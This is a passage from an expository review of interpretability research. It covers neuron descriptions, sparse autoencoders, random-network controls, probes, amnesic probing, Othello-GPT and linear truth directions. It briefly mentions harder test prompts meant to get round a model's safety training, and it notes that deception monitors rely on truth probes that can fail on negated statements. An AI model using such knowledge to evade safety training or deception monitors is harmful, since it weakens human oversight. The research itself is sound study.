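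Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, based on work they did in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme at the company that develops Claude. They looked mainly at what a unit contributes, which is simpler than what activates it, because an MLP unit always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

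A unit can pass Shone and Dunlap's test and still be hard to predict, which this figure does not capture. For example, one unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the probability of "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description, which covers only what activates the unit, does not mention "John". The unit has a single effect on the output, but it responds to both hacking tools and the Bible, so someone who knew only that it promotes "John" would struggle to predict every text that activates it.

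### Strong activations, easy comparisons and single concepts

All these figures depend on which activations researchers count. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on those above a unit's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They have a better reason for this than earlier researchers had, because their ablation suggests that the model depends little on the rest. But the ablation measures loss averaged over a great deal of text, so removing weak activations could disrupt a rare behaviour and barely change the average. Rare behaviours are often the ones that safety researchers most want to explain.

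The sparsity result also looks less striking on a wider set of models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With its units included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active units under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent if all units are ranked together and the same rise in loss is allowed. inneratom-ai also measured how many units each of 23 open models must keep to stay within that 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of units per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every unit had a perfect description, nobody could read that many to find out why a model chose a word.

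inneratom-ai also found that the router can make units look more selective than they are. An expert that receives only certain kinds of token will contain units that activate on only those kinds. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made units look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

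The 95 per cent accuracy comes from an easy comparison. Most random passages have nothing to do with a unit's topic, so the judge can tell them from passages that activate the unit even when the description is much too broad. Suppose a unit responds only to Colorado but is described as responding to "American states". The judge would still do well, because passages about Colorado fit the description and most random passages do not. If tested on passages about Utah or Nevada, however, it would wrongly predict that the unit responds to them.

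How often a positive prediction is right also depends on how often the unit activates. Suppose a judge is right about 95 per cent of the passages that activate a unit and 95 per cent of those that don't. If one passage in a hundred activates the unit, then among 10,000 passages the judge will correctly predict activation for 95 and wrongly predict it for 495, so 16 per cent of its positive predictions will be right. Someone using the unit as an alarm would care more about this figure than about the 95 per cent.

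The share of units that respond to one concept depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one concept, which Cammarata concedes is partly a matter of choice. One unit in the essay responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. That could be one concept with weaker associations or three related concepts. Counting positive and negative poles separately also changes the share, because a unit that responds to two unrelated things, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles. Cammarata argues that why things share a unit matters more than the exact percentage, and describes how one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself" as well. This history explains the combination, but someone who knew only that the unit detected "iy" would not have predicted the last step.

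Different texts might change the results again, as they did for BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters, another LessWrong contributor, asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including nonsense, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. The post also proposes that, as a baseline, any explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

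In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose units partly by their descriptions and top-activating passages, and used them to detect harmful text without further training. The units generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

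## Comparisons with random networks, random labels and random features

When Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in BERT, random directions produced them as often as real units did. If a method would score 0.9 whether or not the network had learned anything, that score is not evidence either way. Researchers therefore also run their methods where there should be nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights, and measure how much better the methods do in the real case.

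This practice has a precedent in work on saliency maps for image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can help to debug a model only if it depends on the model's learned parameters. They replaced trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they used a network trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM depended on neither the parameters nor the training data.

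*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The method now highlighted the right object and passed the randomisation test, giving visibly different maps for a random network. A method can therefore fail a randomisation test because the test material doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones.

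### Random labels for probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimate this by setting the probe a task that the network cannot have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, they draw one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag. "Keys" might always count as a verb and "cabinet" as an adjective, so the probe has to memorise the tags. They then compute

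selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe predicted the real tag for 97.2 per cent of words and the random tag for 71.2 per cent. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the larger probe gained 0.1 points on real tags but 21.6 on random tags, which have to be memorised, its slightly higher accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Making the hidden layer much smaller raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, reduced the larger probe's selectivity to 4.1.

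The two probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, although the corpus treats them as singular proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself.

Selectivity can change how representations compare with each other. These are the linear probe's results, in per cent, on two layers of ELMo and on an untrained network that processes the same word vectors:

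| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on a network that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer does encode grammar, because its probe reaches similar accuracy while relying less on the identity of each word. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Almost all of the gain in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the random tags, which could happen simply because the layer retains less information about word identity.

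The random-tag column also casts doubt on the method's assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. The same probe scored 75.7 per cent on random tags with one representation and 65.2 with another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption after its new kind of probe ranked last on selectivity, contrary to the paper's other evidence. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single tag in the control task, so the best solution is a lookup table. Success on random tags shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. Voita and Titov use description length, which at least removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

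### A flexible probe on random word vectors

A more direct control replaces the language model's internal states with random vectors. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, trained probes to predict how strongly a speaker emphasised each word of an audiobook, on a three-level scale. Always choosing a word's most common level gives an accuracy of 62.0 per cent. Their most flexible probe, a small recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, scored 67.8 per cent on the internal states of the language model Qwen3.8 27B and 66.6 per cent on random vectors, with one fixed vector per word.

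The second figure shows that the probe could achieve nearly all of the first from the words and labels alone, so the first is not good evidence that the model represents emphasis in context. A linear probe is more informative here because it sees one position at a time and cannot combine neighbouring words. It scored 62.9 per cent on the model's embedding layer, which encodes each word without context, and 66.7 per cent on the best later layer. The model's processing after the embedding layer therefore added 3.8 percentage points to the linear probe's accuracy.

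The flexible probe's margin may also be small because there was little more information to find. No text-only system scored above 68.8 per cent, and when two people read the same text aloud, their labels agreed for only 63.8 per cent of words.

### Predicting activations from properties

Random labels are less useful when two real properties go together. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe may read a word's identity and get its part of speech as a by-product. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, a paper for the conference EMNLP, separate such properties by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from known properties of the input. Its error is the unexplained variance,

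UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²,

where SS_res is the squared prediction error and SS_tot is the total variation in the activations. They fit the regression with every property, remove one, and fit it again. The rise in UV measures what that property contributes beyond the others.

Suppose UV is 0.40 with everything included, 0.45 without syntax and 0.55 without word identity. Syntax then explains 5 per cent of the total variance beyond what the other features in the regression explain, and word identity explains 15 per cent. If syntax were merely a stand-in for word identity, removing it would leave UV at 0.40.

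In BERT and in several versions of the speech model wav2vec2, removing either kind of information raised UV, and removing word information raised it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that these models encode syntax beyond what the words alone explain. This is less certain because they represented words by fastText vectors, which may omit information about a word that its syntactic labels then supply. Their syntactic properties also included the word's position and the sentence length. BERT receives each position as input, so some of the contribution attributed to syntax may come from position rather than grammar.

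The method gives clearer evidence that a property can be easy to read from the activations yet account for little of them. In the basic version of wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but speech sounds contributed more to the reconstruction than speaker identity did. Shen and colleagues warn that such rankings depend partly on how detailed the description of each property is. Like ordinary probing, the method does not involve intervening in the model.

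### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs learn features from any activations they are trained on, including those of an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of those models. Some random versions used the weights from before training. Others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained word vectors. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

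For each SAE, a language model described 100 features from passages that activated them, then judged whether marked tokens in other passages activated each feature. The score is the probability of ranking a real case above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random inputs stayed near chance. But the random versions did worse in small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters.

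The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that activates only on "keys" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on four tokens has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise, because most features responded to one or a few tokens. A description like "the word 'keys'" is easy to write and apply, which helps to explain why these features scored well. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a meaningless feature that activates on unrelated words would also have high entropy.

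### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training. In the main experiments, these directions followed the overall spread of real activations.
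- In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate a feature, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. In the interpretability test, a language model used a description of a feature to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages were random text that did not activate the feature, the same easy comparison that Tigges and colleagues used for units. Partly random SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

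Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on it. Causal editing replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place the city in Japan but still give French as its language, and the score averages success at the change with success at leaving other facts alone. The best partly random SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The two figures come from different versions, as these results for one SAE design show:

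| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random version matched the fully trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure, across two language models, with three training runs per SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is only weak evidence of equality. The paper's statement that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although the gaps are small enough to be worrying. A probing score of 0.69 from random directions is not surprising, because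 some of the tens of thousands of features will track a concept by chance.

The interpretation of the editing result depends on how random the soft-frozen decoder is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature's direction. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restriction leaves considerable room for learning. The fully frozen decoder, whose directions cannot change, scored only 0.55. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the soft-frozen score from 0.73 to 0.68, so a nearly random decoder still did fairly well.

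In a later layer of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained SAE, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to make the intended change but leave everything else intact. A tie at that level is therefore not evidence of what the SAE did or didn't learn.

### Features known in advance

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity, and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction.

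When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

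TopK allows the same number of active features on every input, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. On real activations, partly random TopK SAEs again scored close to fully trained ones, so Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the artificial data. But they also argue that the usual scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. It is still unknown whether its advantage extends to language models.

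### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a general lesson from such results. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many points in the brain that some passed by chance, and it did not correct for this.

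The paper proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate from a limited sample of a network's behaviour. Researchers have to choose which questions q the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure an error D. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

For a circuit, the questions might ask what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Another sample of inputs could lead to another circuit, so the paper asks researchers to report how much the explanation varies, and to report all of them if several fit equally well. It also asks for a test against an explicit alternative, such as a network of the same design with random weights. If B random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

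p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none match, 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

On 1,000 film reviews, linear probes predicted sentiment from every layer of BERT far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.

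The paper calls explanations estimates. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm might object, but the paper replies that they would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. It also concedes that beating a random network is a weak test, which several incompatible explanations may pass.

### Real structure in random networks

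The comparison assumes that a random network contains nothing to find, which is not quite true. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz + ε, where z lists their strengths, most of them zero, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The feature directions have changed, but the same few features are active. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that small random networks with non-linear units also preserve this structure, and may even make activations look sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes in transformers. Either way, an SAE feature labelled "keys" in a random transformer may really respond to "keys". The label would then be correct without describing anything the model learned in training.

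Both SAE papers treat their tied scores as a criticism of the scoring methods, and neither concludes that SAEs find nothing. That is fair, but good scores were a main reason to think that SAE features are the model's own. The results on artificial data are more direct evidence against three of the designs, because the true features in that data were known.

Heap and colleagues cite an experiment on transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because individual words are rare and meaningful, so a random network can inherit interpretable features from its input.

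A suitable control keeps what the input provides and randomises the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to a probe that predicts the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. After passing through random layers, they still gave about 0.38, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random layers. For verb agreement, one could keep the trained word vectors, randomise the layers, and probe for the subject's number at "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". The probe might do well, because even random attention heads carry some information about "keys" to that position. Only the trained model's margin over this control would be evidence of something learned in those layers.

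## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can pass every comparison with random labels and random networks and still read information that plays no part in the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on data in which a chosen property could not help with the task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the pairs from a large collection in which both sentences had a singular subject, so telling singular from plural did not help a network. They did the same for past-tense verbs and singular objects. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally many pairs from the full collection.

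Probes read the properties about equally well from both kinds of network. In one recurrent network, a probe for tense was right 82.8 per cent of the time when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9 per cent when the tenses varied, against 50 per cent by chance. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy with the restricted data fell from 72–83 per cent to 61–71 per cent, but restricting the data still made little difference.

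Some plural subjects probably remained in the data, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with a parser whose labels agreed with existing ones only 88 to 89 per cent of the time. Their artificial task avoids this problem. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe detected it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have the capacity.

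These networks predate transformers, but current models also retain much surplus information. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three image-and-text models and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Linear probes recovered almost every attribute of the scene, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. The models' scores for "Yes" and "No" contained mainly information that affects the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. The surplus is not necessarily a flaw, since a user's next question could be about any part of the picture.

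These results support Belinkov's warning that a model may not use what a probe can read. It is less clear whether models are more likely to use properties that probes can read easily. Belinkov cites one study in which models tended to rely on properties with short description lengths, and another in which the features that probes read best were not the ones that mattered when the model learned to predict the property.

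### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on the last layer of BERT:

1. Fit a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, to the activations h.
2. Remove whatever lies along the probe's direction w, using h ← h − (w·h)w, where w has length 1. The probe now gets the same reading for every word.
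3. Fit a new probe to the remaining activations, remove its direction too, and continue until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations, and measure its accuracy.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions.

The repetition is necessary because a network can hold the same information along several directions. A property with many classes also needs a direction for each class, so the total can reach hundreds. Elazar and colleagues counted a property as used by BERT only if removing it did more damage than removing random directions. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the drop.

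The table gives their results in per cent. Unaltered BERT scored about 94 per cent at predicting words because this version of the test left the word visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common class | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
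| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could tell where phrases start and end, but that BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. They also found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much removing it harmed BERT's predictions. This is weak evidence, because it rests on only six properties and compares raw accuracies with very different baselines. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing, but it shows only that BERT didn't need the copy of this information in its last layer. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers, as they point out. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing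 phrase boundaries did slightly more damage than removing random directions.

The result for grammatical relations has a different weakness. The procedure removed 738 directions from a space with 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones, so by the method's own rule the results gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

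Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise ways of removing a property. Mean projection takes the average activation for each class, subtracts the average for all the other classes, and removes only the resulting directions. Grammatical relations have 41 classes, so this removed 41 directions, compared with 779 when they repeated the original procedure. LEACE provably removes all the information that a linear probe could read. Removing grammatical relations lowered word accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent with mean projection and to 86.8 per cent with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference. Removing fine-grained parts of speech lowered accuracy to 65.4 per cent with mean projection and 71.0 per cent with LEACE.

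BERT therefore seems to use both properties, but far less than the original figures suggested. Most of the 87-point drop for grammatical relations must have come from removing other information along with them. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the tests on names and phrase boundaries.

### Othello-GPT

Removing information can show that a model depends on it. A more demanding test is to change the information and check whether the model's output changes to match. The best-known success of this kind involves the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

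In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5", and the network never received a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

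They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at best, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer so that the network could not restore the original board from unaltered activations. They then compared the N legal moves on the new board with the network's top N predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Such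 boards could not have appeared in the training games, so memory of similar games is an unlikely explanation.

The board state can be read linearly from the model's activations, but the first linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. A disc is black if it is mine and I play black, or if it is yours and I play white, and a linear probe cannot compute this "exclusive or".

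This also made the edits simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream:

x ← x + αw.

This lowered the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

### A world model or many local rules

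The edits suggest that Othello-GPT first computes the board state and then derives the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about mid-game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right. Edits still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network runs several circuits in parallel. Near the end of the game, for instance, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may often be enough.

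In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in single units. They cite a unit, described by earlier researchers, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. To find more, they fitted small decision trees that predict a unit's activation from the board. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 units.

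Singh and colleagues then tested whether the units did what the trees implied. For each square, they ablated the units linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern was present, and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the move legal. The effect was selective, but the move fell below a hundredth of its original probability in only 5.8 per cent of cases with the linked pattern, compared with 1.5 per cent with a different one. They infer that their account misses other mechanisms.

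A network that follows local rules could still have an internal board, because it could use those rules to fill in the board and find legal moves on it. The two accounts differ more in what they predict for unfamiliar tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and checked its guesses for other games. If a network organises games by their boards, it should make the same guess for two move sequences that lead to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. On a second measure, which rewards different guesses for different boards, prior training lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.62.

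Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one, so the networks seemed to recover just enough of the board for their original task. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) had already reported a similar result for the version of Othello-GPT trained on real games. When two different openings led to the same board, that model usually failed to treat them alike.

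These results limit the claim that Othello-GPT has a general model of the game, but they do not contradict the results of the edits. Li and colleagues tested what their network uses to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested what carries over to a new task. Vafa and colleagues' networks were also less accurate, and their top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time.

More probing cannot settle whether the model uses what a probe can read. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model. It shows that the finding is not limited to one network, but it is still only evidence that the board is readable, which few people doubted.

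The evidence from chess is more negative. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games and built opponents that tried to provoke illegal replies while playing only legal moves. One opponent looked for moves after which the model gave an illegal reply a high probability, and it succeeded in nearly every game against most of the models. Another looked for moves that made a probe misread the board. This should also have been effective if the models relied on the board that the probe reads, but it was much weaker. Against the model trained on ten million random games, for example, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the first opponent.

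Even when the second opponent succeeded, probe errors were usually not the cause. In models trained in the standard way on the largest datasets, only 14 to 19 per cent of the illegal replies would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. In the other cases, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's reading were almost perpendicular to those that would most improve the model's prediction.

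They conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their models, which goes further than the evidence. Their probes read only the last layer, and a model may already have used the board by then. They did not edit the board at an earlier layer, which Li and colleagues had done. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, the safer conclusion is that the models make little use of the copy of the board in the last layer.

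### Directions for truth

In a game, the rules determine the correct board. Researchers have looked for something comparable in ordinary language, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Such a direction could be useful because, as Fedzechkina and colleagues note, a model's hidden layers sometimes contain the right answer when its output is wrong. Monitors for deception rely on a similar idea.

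Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), fitted linear probes to a model's activations on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements about other topics. The probes often transferred, which makes it less likely that they had just learned facts about cities. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. A direction computed from the difference between the average activations of true and false statements had a stronger effect than one fitted for accuracy, even though both classified statements well.

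Transfer has been much less reliable for negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that earlier truth probes failed on sentences that differed from the training sentences mainly by a "not". Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the activations are

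h = t·g + t·p·q,

where g and q are perpendicular directions. For affirmative statements, h = t(g + q), so a probe trained only on these learns the direction g + q. For negated statements, h = t(g − q), and the probe's reading becomes

t(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

If g and q are equally long, the reading is always zero and the probe does no better than chance. If q is longer, the probe classifies true statements as false. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate g, the part that tracks truth in both. Success on several topics can be misleading, because if all the statements are affirmative, g and q always occur together and no change of topic will separate them. The same could happen with another property that nobody thought to vary, such as whether a claim is widely believed.

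### Interventions that mislead

An intervention is better evidence of use than a probe, but it can also mislead researchers about where or how a model uses information. For example, to locate a fact such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, researchers add noise to the tokens that name the subject, restore the original activations at one layer, and measure how far the right answer recovers. If restoring a layer helps a great deal, editing that layer's weights seems a natural way to change the fact.

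In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoration helped most were not the ones where edits worked best, and that restoration results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Restoration is meant to find places that carry the fact when the model runs normally, while an edit needs only a place from which it can override the answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer.

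Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), identified a problem with patching a single direction. Suppose n is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and a model has three units:

- A equals n, but no later layer reads it.
- B is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed.
- C equals n, and the output reads it.

The model's preference for "are" over "is" is C + 2B, which normally equals n. A is −1 in the singular sentence and 1 in the plural sentence, and B is 0 in both. Patching the plural sentence's value into the singular sentence along the direction that weights A and B equally raises both units by 1, so A becomes 0 and B becomes 1. C stays at −1, so the preference changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = +1, the same as if the subject were plural.

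The patch uses A, which varies with the subject's number but affects nothing, to activate B, which affects the output but normally never varies. C, which the model normally uses for this task, stays the same. So the patch doesn't show where the model stores the subject's number, even though it appears to. Makelov and colleagues reported similar effects in GPT-2, including when the model works out which of two people receives an object.

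Wu and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply. They argued that the formal definition of the illusion also covers explanations researchers would want to accept, and that the cases in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The arithmetic above holds either way, so the disagreement is about what counts as an illusion and how often it occurs. Patching A and B separately would expose the problem in the example, because neither patch changes the output. In a large network, a similar check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers cannot read and see whether the patch still works.

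### Features that look alike but steer differently

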